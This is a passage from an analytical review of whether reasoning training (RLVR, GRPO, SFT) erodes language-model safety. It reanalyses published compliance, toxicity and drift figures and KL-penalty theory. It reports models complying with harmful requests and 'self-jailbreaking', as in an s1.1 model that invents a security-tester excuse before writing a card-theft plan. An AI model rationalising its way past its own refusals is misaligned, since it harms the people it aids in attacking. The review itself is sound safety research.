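DeepScaleR-1.5B accounts for nearly all the refusals of ethics questions and about two thirds of the stereotyping. Its stereotyping rate under the neutral prompt was 43.04%, while the other two models' rates were 0.00% and 0.16%. The claim that GRPO amplifies stereotypes under neutral prompts therefore depends on results from a single small model.

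The toxicity average depends more on the two Qwen3 models, and the choice of baseline matters. The instruction-tuned average of 17.72% pools all five baselines, including two Qwen2.5 models that scored around 30%. The baselines for the GRPO models scored only 11.93% and 8.55%. Subtracting each model's own baseline before averaging gives toxicity increases of 21.7 points for GRPO, 18.0 for SFT and 0.3 for distillation. By this measure GRPO is worst, whereas Kini and colleagues rank SFT worst using the pooled figures.

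This larger GRPO figure reflects a real difference in toxicity between released models, but RL is still only one possible cause. Both Qwen3 thinking models are compared with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which came out after the original Qwen3-4B and so cannot have been its starting model. They also reason before they answer, while the baseline does not. The audit gives no KL settings for either thinking model.

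### What DeepScaleR inherited

Kini and colleagues treat DeepScaleR-1.5B as the result of applying GRPO to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model card, Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, gives a different starting model. Agentica, a project with links to the University of California, Berkeley, began RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the distilled models in the same audit. The two models being compared have these histories:

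- Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct: the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, then instruction tuning.
- DeepScaleR-1.5B: the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then distillation on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek, then GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems.

The comparison therefore combines the effects of a different base model, distillation, RL and the absence of Qwen's instruction tuning. The card also contradicts the audit's description of the reward. Kini and colleagues write that their GRPO models learned from process reward models, which score intermediate steps, but Agentica scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

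The audit's appendix offers a much better comparison than its main text because it includes the distilled model. Comparing that model with DeepScaleR isolates the effect of the RL stage.

| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Distilled R1, 1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Change in RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral prompt | 11.93 | 23.29 | 23.59 | +0.30 |
| Toxicity score, prompt encouraging toxicity | 27.50 | 36.42 | 36.23 | −0.19 |
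| Toxicity score, prompt forbidding toxicity | 10.49 | 17.95 | 18.52 | +0.57 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral prompt | 16.00 | 39.00 | 43.04 | +4.04 |
| Stereotyped answers, targeted jailbreak | 5.00 | 23.00 | 19.67 | −3.33 |
| Stereotyped answers, untargeted jailbreak | 6.00 | 25.00 | 22.83 | −2.17 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.00 | 49.80 | 46.40 | −3.40 |
| Personal data leaked, no examples | 97.22 | 70.72 | 77.17 | +6.45 |
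| Personal data leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.33 | 40.00 | 50.50 | +10.50 |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of refusing | 42.17 | 4.56 | 6.44 | +1.88 |

Under the neutral prompt, DeepScaleR's toxicity score was 11.66 points higher than the instruction-tuned model's, and 11.36 of those points were already present in the distilled model, before RL. The distilled model also had all of the excess refusals on ethics questions. RL lowered the refusal rate by 3.4 points, only about one and a half standard errors on 1,000 questions. Stereotyping rose under one type of prompt and fell under two others.

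Privacy is the exception. RL increased leaks in all three settings, by 10.5 points when the prompt included examples of someone disclosing personal data. Both reasoning models still leaked less than the instruction-tuned model, so comparing them only with that model shows an improvement and misses the deterioration during RL. The privacy test also comes closest to measuring refusals of improper requests. RL left this behaviour intact, at least when the prompt included examples of refusing. With those examples, the distilled model refused 85.56% of the requests and DeepScaleR refused 86.44%.

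Most of the measured behaviour changed little, and a very short RL stage doesn't explain this. Agentica sampled more than two million answers, about twenty times as many as Ai2 planned for the Tülu 3 8B model, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

This before-and-after comparison covers only one run, so it can't isolate the effect of the penalty. It also provides little evidence about refusals of harmful requests. If the 1.5B distilled model scored near its group's 20% on HADES, it already refused few such requests, so RL could not have removed many refusals. A model with strong refusal training would be a harder test.

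### Keeping the penalty and dropping it

DeepScaleR's model card says that Agentica kept the KL penalty to prevent large drift, but it gives no value for β. Agentica dropped the penalty for a later model trained on programming problems. That model's documentation, *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*, lists "No KL Loss" among the changes to the recipe and names the same starting point as DeepScaleR, a distilled R1 model.

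Kini and colleagues added DeepCoder-1.5B to their toxicity test to check whether training on mathematics caused DeepScaleR's result. The two models scored almost the same, and the researchers concluded that the effect seems to come from GRPO-style training rather than the subject of the problems. A simpler explanation for the similar scores is that both models were trained from the same starting model.

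| Model | KL penalty in RL | Neutral prompt | Encouraging toxicity | Forbidding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | No RL | 23.29 | 36.42 | 17.95 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Kept, β not given | 23.59 | 36.23 | 18.52 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | None | 23.85 | 35.99 | 18.01 |

The last two rows are weak evidence that the penalty made no difference. Besides dropping the penalty, Agentica removed a term that rewarded varied output, loosened the upper clipping limit, ignored answers that ran past the length limit and filtered problems by difficulty. It also trained on about 24,000 programming problems instead of 40,000 mathematics problems. Any of these changes could have offset an effect of the missing penalty. And if DeepScaleR's β was very small, both models trained with little or no penalty.

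A more basic problem is that neither model's toxicity differed much from the distilled model's. There was hardly any change for a penalty to prevent, so the comparison can't show whether a penalty helps. It also measures toxicity rather than compliance with harmful requests, and it includes only one run of each recipe.

Comparing DeepCoder-1.5B with its own starting model is more informative. It trained with no KL penalty, and its toxicity score changed by less than 0.6 points under every type of prompt, so a model can go through RL at β = 0 without becoming noticeably more toxic. Stereotyping rose only slightly in the larger DeepCoder-14B. Compared with its starting model, the 14B distilled R1, the share of statements that drew stereotyped answers rose from 4.00% to 5.63% under untargeted jailbreaks and from 54.00% to 57.02% under targeted ones. The paper gives the distilled models' rates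 as whole percentages, so they may have been rounded. RL did not penalise toxicity or stereotyping in either DeepCoder model, so these results are hard to reconcile with the view that training without a KL penalty reliably damages untrained behaviour.

### Measuring drift

Kini and colleagues propose that reasoning training harms behaviour by broadly shifting the model's output distribution. They measured the shift as the KL divergence of a reasoning model from an earlier model. This is the same calculation as the KL term in RL, but the prompts come from the behaviour tests and cover ethics, news and offensive text instead of mathematics or code.

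The drift measurements cover only 1.5B models. The table shows how far each of the three reasoning models drifted from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For comparison with ordinary instruction tuning, the last column shows how far Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct drifted from its own base model.

| Prompts | DeepScaleR (GRPO) | Distilled R1 | s1.1 (SFT) | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 8.47 | 12.27 | 294.32 | 13.35 |
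| Harmless ethics questions | 19.28 | 26.59 | 409.57 | 8.59 |
| Ethics questions with a jailbreak | 22.57 | 31.81 | 430.43 | 9.50 |
| Toxicity, neutral prompt | 345.65 | 357.40 | 474.24 | 23.38 |
| Toxicity, prompt forbidding toxicity | 324.93 | 330.12 | 465.22 | 16.86 |

The drift figures, like the toxicity scores, indicate that the gap from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct existed before Agentica's RL began. On the toxicity prompts, the distilled model's drift was already about 357 before RL, and DeepScaleR's is about 346. Both are far larger than the 23 by which instruction tuning moved its own model, but GRPO did not cause the difference. On every set of prompts that the researchers tested, DeepScaleR is slightly closer to the instruction-tuned model than its starting model was.

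These divergences don't show that RL barely changed the model, because two models can be equally far from a third while differing greatly from each other. To see how far RL moved DeepScaleR, we would need to measure its divergence from the distilled model, which is also what a KL penalty would normally limit. DeepSeek's distillation had already produced a gap of more than 300 before Agentica's run, so no setting of β in that run could have prevented it.

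The size of the drift is also hard to interpret because KL divergence adds up over tokens, and the toxicity test requires a continuation of about 150 words while the ethics test requires a verdict of one or two. Kini and colleagues note that long reasoning can also add to the total. They split the divergence into a part from the reasoning and a part from the answer given that reasoning, and the first can be large even when the second is small. For example, a model could write reasoning that the earlier model would never have produced and then refuse in the same words. The paper doesn't report drift per token, so readers can't separate differences in length from differences in behaviour.

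Drift predicts harm only moderately well in these data. The SFT model drifted furthest and also had the largest rise in toxicity among the 1.5B models, 28.42 points under the neutral prompt. But the relationship is less clear across prompt sets. The distilled model drifted by only 12 nats on the news questions, yet the share of 2025 questions it declined to answer fell from 29.13% to 13.48%. Declining is desirable when a question lies beyond the model's knowledge. On the toxicity prompts it drifted nearly thirty times as far, and its toxicity score rose by about 11 points. The inequality described earlier cannot turn these drifts into useful limits on behaviour, because it is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats.

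In controlled training experiments, discussed later, drift on the newly learned task predicts how much a model forgets. In the audit, Kini and colleagues found a looser association across a handful of released models with different training histories, and they call their analysis "diagnostic rather than causal". They recommend that developers publish drift on sensitive prompts alongside benchmark scores, as a warning sign, but they did not measure it on the harmful requests in HADES.

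## A paired test that found no safety loss from RLVR

Much of the gap that Kini and colleagues measured came from comparing models with different training histories. A better test compares each reasoning model with its own starting model. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make this comparison for six models trained by RLVR and two trained by SFT. On average, the harmful compliance rate was 3.2 percentage points lower after RLVR and 24.8 points higher after SFT. The researchers conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining safety, and their study is the main evidence against a safety loss. Their KL penalty was also very weak, so the result is directly relevant to training that does little to keep a model close to its starting point.

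### Eight pairs of models

All eight pairs start from models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Two of the four starting models are the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, are instruction-tuned, so they already had refusal behaviour that RLVR could weaken.

Cho and colleagues trained three of the RLVR models and used existing models for the other three. Two of those came from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, in which Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to ten base models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. The third came from Code-R1, a project that trained on programming problems. The two SFT models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, are both versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on written reasoning traces.

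Each model answered 1,418 harmful requests from five sets:

- BeaverTails (1,000 requests), which covers many kinds of harm
- I-CoNa (178), on hate speech
- I-PhysicalSafety (100), on physically dangerous acts
- Q-Harm (100), a set of harmful questions
- I-Controversial (40), on polarising subjects such as immigration

Two automatic judges scored the answers. A small language model rated harmfulness from 0 to 4, and the HarmBench classifier labeled each answer harmful or not. The harmful compliance rate comes from the classifier's labels. The classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a garbled attempt to help counts as harmless. Neither judge measured refusals separately.

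Cho and colleagues put the requests in a bare template that ended with "Let's think step by step", without a system prompt or the special markers of Qwen's chat format. They had trained their own models with the same template, so the test would catch a change that appears only in that format. But the instruction-tuned models normally work as assistants in a different format, and the researchers found that changing the template changed the harmfulness scores. They added no jailbreaks to the requests, though DeepSeek-R1 and the 8B Tülu 3 model had shown their clearest weaknesses under jailbreaks.

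### The pooled result and its one-sided test

The researchers subtracted the starting model's result from the trained model's for every prompt, then averaged the differences over all prompts and pairs. Positive numbers mean more harm after training.

| Training | Change in harmfulness score (0 to 4) | 95% interval | Change in harmful compliance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −0.019 | −0.040 to 0.006 | −3.2 points | −4.1 to −2.3 |
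| SFT | +0.828 | 0.784 to 0.871 | +24.8 points | 22.7 to 26.7 |

The p-values for RLVR, 0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the rate, come from a one-sided test of no change against an increase in harm. When measured harm decreases, such a test gives a p-value above one half, and a clear decrease gives a value close to 1. The p-value of 1.000 therefore reflects only a fall in the average, not near-certainty that safety did not change. A test for a decrease would have given a value near zero, and the interval for the rate excludes zero.

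The interval is also too narrow for a claim about RLVR in general. It treats the results on thousands of prompts as independent, although they come from six training runs on four starting models. Taking each run's average change as a single observation gives a rough 95% interval of −13 to +7 points. This interval is wide because the change differed greatly between runs, and it varied with the starting model.

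### Results by starting model

The next table gives harmful compliance rates on BeaverTails with the published standard errors. The standard error of each change is calculated as if the two measurements were independent. It is probably somewhat too large, because both models answered the same prompts, which normally makes a difference more precise. The last column averages over all 1,418 prompts.

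| Starting model | Training | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Change on all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.1 ± 1.4 | 28.2 ± 1.4 | +2.1 ± 2.0 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 52.6 ± 1.6 | −10.0 ± 2.2 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 38.0 ± 1.5 | −24.6 ± 2.1 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.3 ± 1.1 | 17.1 ± 1.2 | +2.8 ± 1.6 | +2.3 |
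| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.3 ± 1.1 | 14.9 ± 1.1 | +0.6 ± 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.9 ± 0.9 | 15.7 ± 1.2 | +5.8 ± 1.5 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, OpenThinker | 9.9 ± 0.9 | 27.5 ± 1.4 | +17.6 ± 1.7 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT, s1.1 | 9.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 1.6 | +40.4 ± 1.8 | +34.3 |

The whole pooled decrease comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The six RLVR figures in the last column average −3.3 points, close to the published −3.2. Without the two Math-7B pairs, the average is +2.4 points, and all four remaining pairs moved towards more harm.

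Among the instruction-tuned models, only the 32B model's increase on BeaverTails is clearly larger than the noise, at almost four standard errors. The other judge's harmfulness score for that model also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35, which is nearly five standard errors. The increase for the 7B model trained on mathematics is 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. The increases for the code model and the base model Qwen2.5-7B are about one standard error or less.

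The 32B model's compliance rose on BeaverTails but not on the other four sets, where it gave harmful answers to 40 of 418 requests in total before training and 39 after. If compliance had risen there as it did on BeaverTails, the model would have given about 64 harmful answers after training. RL may have weakened refusals of some kinds of request that BeaverTails covers and the smaller sets don't. There was only one 32B RLVR run, so another run with the same settings might also have produced different changes in compliance.

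The losses are modest, but the 32B model gave 58 more harmful answers per thousand requests after training, an increase of more than half. The pooled average does not show that RLVR maintained safety, because the result for a maths-specialised base model offsets that increase.

### The fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a harmful answer to nearly two thirds of the BeaverTails requests before RL, so it had little safety to lose. The large fall in that rate after RL could mean that the model declined more often or that it gave worse answers. The results from the two judges suggest worse answers. GRPO lowered the harmful compliance rate by 10.0 points, but the harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.86, about one standard error. REINFORCE++, a different RL algorithm, cut the rate by 24.6 points, but the score was still 2.76 out of 4. If the model had begun to refuse a quarter of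 the requests, the score should have fallen much more. Both measurements would fit answers that stayed on the harmful subject but became too vague or muddled for the HarmBench classifier to count as harmful, though only reading the answers could confirm this.

The REINFORCE++ run did not make the model better at mathematics overall, either. The trained model scored 57.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 63.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It did improve on the AIME 2024 competition.

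It is also unclear which model this run started from. Cho and colleagues name Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model in their list of models and in the text, but their table of reasoning results places the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The maths model is more likely, because the trained model's 66.2% on school word problems is close to the maths model's 65.6% and far below the instruction-tuned model's 91.4%. If the run had started from the instruction-tuned model, its compliance rate on BeaverTails would have risen from 14.3% to 38.0%, and the pooled change for RLVR would be about +4 points.

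### How much the models learned

A model can also keep its refusals because training barely changed it. The two instruction-tuned models that the researchers trained themselves gained little from RL. On MATH500, the 7B model's score fell from 77.2% to 76.2%, and the 32B model's rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7B model solved two more than before and the 32B model one more.

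The choice of training problems could explain this. The training set was GSM8K, a set of school word problems, according to the main text, but the harder MATH set according to the appendix. The 7B and 32B models already solved 91% and 96% of GSM8K's test problems. Under GRPO, a problem that the model always solves provides no training signal. The researchers also stopped training early, which further limited how much the models could change.

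The borrowed models learned more. The two from SimpleRL-Zoo gained 13.6 and 16.6 points on MATH500, but they started as base models. Code-R1 started from an instruction-tuned model and gained an average of 4 to 5 points across three coding tests. Its compliance rate hardly changed, so it seems to be the best support for the paper's conclusion.

The Code-R1 pair is not a true before-and-after comparison. In *Code-R1*, Liu and Zhang (2025) name Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M as their starting model, but Cho and colleagues compare the result with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a different release. The "1M" release may have refused more or less often than the other even before RL. This affects the second judge's result too. On BeaverTails, the code model's harmfulness score was 0.25 lower than that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a difference of more than four standard errors, but some or all of that difference may have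 existed before RL.

So none of the six RLVR pairs meets all three conditions that would make a trade-off between safety and capability easiest to see: a starting model trained to refuse, the correct checkpoint for comparison, and a substantial gain in reasoning.

### RLVR compared with SFT

The comparison with SFT is cleanest at 32B, because one RLVR model and both SFT models start from the same model. Over the five sets, compliance rose by 4.0 points after RLVR, 15.2 after SFT on the OpenThinker data and 34.3 after SFT on the s1.1 data. Noise between prompts cannot explain gaps this large. The effect of SFT varied, however. On hate speech requests, OpenThinker complied slightly less often than its starting model (5.6% against 6.7%), while s1.1's rate tripled.

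The SFT models also learned far more mathematics. OpenThinker scored 93.2% on MATH500 and s1.1 scored 91.6%, against 82.2% for the RLVR model. On AIME 2024 they solved 18 and 16 of the 30 problems, while the RLVR model solved 5. Training thus changed the RLVR model very little compared with the SFT models. RLVR might still be safer than SFT for the same gain in reasoning, but these runs can't show that.

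Cho and colleagues attribute RLVR's advantage over SFT to the checkable reward, but the methods also differ in the text the model learns from. SFT makes the model imitate text from another source, while RLVR trains it on answers it wrote itself. The reasoning learned through SFT may itself weaken refusals. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found models reasoning their way around their own safety training after benign maths or code training. Cho and colleagues' study has no RL run with a different kind of reward, so it cannot isolate the effect of a checkable one.

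### The optimal policy

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that RLVR should preserve safety. In this argument, the model answers a prompt x in two steps. It first picks a "token path" r, one of a finite number of patterns that an answer can follow, and then writes the words. Each path has a fixed probability g(r) of leading to a correct answer and s(r) of leading to a safe one. Training can change only how often the model takes each path.

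Let p₀(r) be the reference model's probability of taking path r, and q(r) the trained model's. For one prompt, the objective is

F(q) = Σ q(r) · g(r) − β · Σ q(r) · log( q(r) / p₀(r) )

The solution reweights the reference model's paths by the exponential of reward divided by β:

p*(r) = p₀(r) · exp( g(r) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(r) · exp( g(r) / β ) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why p* is optimal, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

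F(q) = β · log Z − β · KL( q ‖ p* )

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*, so p* gives the maximum. This is the same formula used to show how DeepSeek's moving reference weakened the penalty, applied to paths instead of whole answers.

The change in safety follows directly. Write w(r) = exp( g(r) / β ) for the factor by which training reweights a path, and let E₀ and Cov₀ be the mean and covariance under the reference model. Then

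change in safety = Cov₀( s, w ) / E₀[ w ]

The paper presents the absolute value of the right-hand side as an upper bound, but its proof shows that the two sides are equal. If g and s are statistically independent, which roughly means that safe paths are as likely to be correct as unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. This is the paper's main theoretical result, and it holds for any β above zero.

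Refusals are an obvious case where safety and reward are not independent. Suppose a training problem asks for a dangerous chemical calculation with a checkable answer, and the reference model refuses half the time and otherwise answers correctly. The correct answer earns the full reward but is unsafe, and a safe refusal earns nothing. At a small β, the covariance formula gives a change in safety of −0.5, so safety falls from 50% to almost zero. Ordinary mathematics problems rarely create this conflict, so a weak link between safety and reward is plausible for them.

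### What the second bound allows

For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a second bound. The change in safety can be at most the square root of the χ² divergence between the optimal model and the reference:

|change in safety| ≤ √χ², where χ² = E₀[ ( p*(r) / p₀(r) − 1 )² ]

Safety is a probability, so it can never change by more than 1, and a bound of 1 or more says nothing. With a pass/fail reward it is easy to work out when this happens. Let every path be either correct or incorrect, and let p be the reference model's success rate on the prompt. As β approaches zero, the optimal model takes only correct paths, in the same proportions as before. The ratio p*/p₀ is then 1/p for a correct path and 0 for an incorrect one, so

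χ² = p · (1/p)² − 1 = (1 − p) / p

The bound becomes √((1 − p)/p), where p is the reference model's success rate on a problem. If the reference model solves a problem 80% of the time, the bound is 0.5, which would allow safety to fall by 50 percentage points. The bound reaches 1 at a success rate of 50% and exceeds 1 for harder problems, so it is uninformative for the problems from which the model has most to learn.

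A sharper bound holds in this limit, because conditioning on an event of probability p can change the probability of any other event by at most 1 − p. That gives 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the easier problem, and 0.5 instead of 1 for the harder one. The chemical example above reaches this bound exactly, so no general bound could be tighter.

A β of 0.0001 is practically at the limit, and so is the 0.05 Ai2 used for the 8B Tülu 3 model. With a reward of 1, a β of 0.05 multiplies the weight of a correct path relative to an incorrect one by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Only a β near 1 would make much difference. At a success rate of 50%, it lowers the second bound from 1 to 0.46. In this theory, the values developers use all allow nearly the same loss of safety once training reaches the optimum. Any protection from a larger β would have to come from slowing or redirecting training before that point,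 which the theory doesn't describe.

### From mathematics to harmful requests

The theory has a more basic gap, because its solution treats each prompt separately. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target task. If every answer to a harmful request earns zero, the factor w is the same for every path, and the optimal model answers exactly as the reference model does.

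That conclusion would hold if training could change a model's answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on algebra can also change its answers to harmful requests. Neither bound includes this effect.

The paper's own measurements do not fit the theory closely. Cho and colleagues predict that the choice of RL algorithm should not matter, since GRPO and REINFORCE++ have the same optimum, and they describe the two algorithms' safety results as nearly identical. This is roughly true of the harmfulness score on BeaverTails, but the compliance rates after training from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were 52.6% with GRPO and 38.0% with REINFORCE++, almost seven standard errors apart. The runs may have stopped short of the optimum, or other settings may have differed, since one of the two models came from SimpleRL-Zoo,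 but in either case the theory does not predict how these models behave.

### The strength of the penalty

The paper describes its method as KL-regularised RLVR, but the penalty was weak even by the standards of reasoning models. Its appendix gives β as 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. These settings follow the recipe of Zeng and colleagues, who used 0.0001 for models of up to 14 billion parameters and 0.001 for larger ones. The two checkpoints from SimpleRL-Zoo were therefore trained with a β of 0.0001. The Code-R1 project page gives no value for β.

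The KL coefficient for the 7B model was a tenth of the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early study of RLHF, found that values of around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Those are at least a hundred times the 7B coefficient, but the comparison is rough because that study used a learned reward and a different algorithm.

Because the penalty was so weak, the small changes in the instruction-tuned models are evidence that RLVR can leave most refusals in place without a strong one, at least over short runs with little learning. A comparison with Tülu 3 supports this. Relative to the reward, the penalty on the 8B Tülu model was about fifty times stronger than the one on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Tülu model's safety score fell by 1.7 points during RLVR, and the Qwen model's harmful compliance rose by 2.3 points. The tests, models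 and amounts of training all differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but if the penalty strongly protected safety, the gap should have been larger.

Cho and colleagues trained no model without the KL penalty (β = 0) and did not vary β at a fixed model size, so the study cannot show that the penalty prevented harm. The 32B model had the larger β and the largest increase in harmful compliance, but its size could explain the increase.

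Refusals could also survive for reasons that would apply even without a KL penalty (β = 0). *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that already appears consistently in a model's sampled answers. A model with strong safety training rarely writes a harmful answer, so RL rarely has one to reward. In mathematics training, the sampled answers are attempts at mathematics problems, so the reward never directly favours helping with a harmful request.

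## The same models with reasoning switched on and off

In the paired test, SFT on reasoning traces raised harmful compliance far more than RLVR did, and ordinary SFT has no KL penalty to weaken. The written reasoning may therefore cause much of the safety loss. A model trained to work through every request at length may reason its way to an answer it would otherwise decline to give, whatever the value of β in a later RL stage. This is easier to test in models that can answer either with written reasoning (reasoning mode) or without it (direct mode).

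### One set of weights, two modes

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions covering seven kinds of harm. A reward model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer answers. On questions about deception, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.90 with reasoning off and 0.71 with it on. The gap in average score doesn't show how many more answers were harmful. If the reward model scored the reasoning too, the answers themselves may differ less than the scores do.

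The same paper reports a larger gap between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.35 against 0.91 on deception). As in the audit by Kini and colleagues, the two models have different training histories, whereas testing one model in two modes avoids that difference.

Other tests of this kind gave mixed results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, with 32 answers per prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. Four classifiers judged only the final answers. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome in both modes. Where the outcome changed, reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of prompt, so reasoning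 mostly shifted the models' overall willingness to answer.

The effect also depends on model size. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B) and the largest (235B) riskier, but it made mid-sized models refuse more often and give less usable harmful detail. This conflicts with Jia and colleagues' result if the 8B model counts as mid-sized. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as agents that use tools. Reasoning made all four more vulnerable to attacks hidden in tool output or in the agent's code. It had a weaker effect on attacks through the surrounding environment and sometimes protected against them.

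Direct mode still produces some reasoning. On AIME 2024 problems, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens in direct mode, compared with 11,394 in reasoning mode. If direct answers to harmful requests also contain some reasoning, the gap between modes understates the effect of reasoning.

Since both modes use identical weights, the gap between them can't by itself be credited to β. But training may still have shaped the reasoning mode, and a KL penalty could have affected that training. In terms of harmful compliance rates,

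gap after RL = gap before RL + (change in reasoning mode − change in direct mode)

The penalty can affect only how much harmful compliance changes in each mode during RL, and testing only the finished model doesn't measure either change. Suppose that before RL a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in direct mode and 15% in reasoning mode, and RL adds 10 points to both. The gap is still 10 points, although harmful compliance in direct mode has tripled. None of these studies tested both modes before and after RL, so they don't show how much of each gap RL created.

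### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach use the term self-jailbreaking for reasoning that adds an excuse to comply with a harmful request when the prompt contains none. In one example, a user asks s1.1-7B for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model writes in its reasoning that this is a serious crime, then adds that the user might be a security professional testing defences. It then writes the plan.

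The researchers gave nine reasoning models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test set and allowed at most 500 tokens of reasoning for each. GPT-5 rated the final answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), and any score above 1 counted as harmful. Harmful compliance was below 5% for the starting models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. The threshold is low, since a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail scores 2, but the threshold alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

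| Reasoning model | Starting model listed | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | SFT |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen | SFT |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 | SFT |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | Phi-4-mini | SFT and RL |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Instruct | RL |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3 | RL |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3 | Unknown |

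Yong and Bach conclude that self-jailbreaking also arises from RL alone, but their two RL models are weak evidence for this. According to a footnote, Nvidia trained the Nemotron model from a distilled R1 model, so SFT came first and may have caused the whole rise. For UniReason, "Qwen3" could refer to either a base model or a finished assistant that could already reason. If RL began from the base model, there was little refusal training to lose. Yong and Bach don't report β for either model.

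The two distilled R1 models also started from base models, which rarely refuse often enough to keep compliance below 5%. Yong and Bach therefore probably compared them with related instruction-tuned models.

The s1.1 models provide the clearest evidence. All three began as instruction-tuned models and learned to reason by SFT on only 1,000 examples, without any RL, so a weak KL penalty can't explain their loss of safety. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar loss with Llama Guard as the judge: on StrongREJECT, 5.4% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were unsafe, compared with 62.0% from s1.1-7B. Yong and Bach found none of the most common rationalising phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the training data, so the model did not simply copy them.

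In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the reasoning models to label the requests safe or unsafe, the models chose "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This second result is limited evidence that the models can tell harmful requests from safe ones, because every request was harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

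Yong and Bach also tested whether the excuses affect the model's decision or only accompany one it has already made. They measured two patterns in s1.1-7B's activations, one linked to compliance and one to perceived harmfulness. In 102 hand-checked cases, a sentence containing an excuse raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness measure by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, both measures barely moved. Artificially restoring the harmfulness pattern after a sentence with an excuse made the model refuse more often. The excuses therefore seem to influence the answer, at least in this model.

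Self-jailbreaking still explains only part of the loss. Across the nine models, between 20% and 60% of harmful answers followed reasoning that contained a rationalising sentence. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher shares, nearly 80% of unsafe answers in its main analysis and 93.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Its broader definition includes reasoning that notes the danger and then decides that a warning is enough. Such cases made up more than half of those it counted for every model. Its prompts, from the WildJailbreak set, also included jailbreaks, whereas Yong and Bach's main test used plain requests.

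### The refusal cliff

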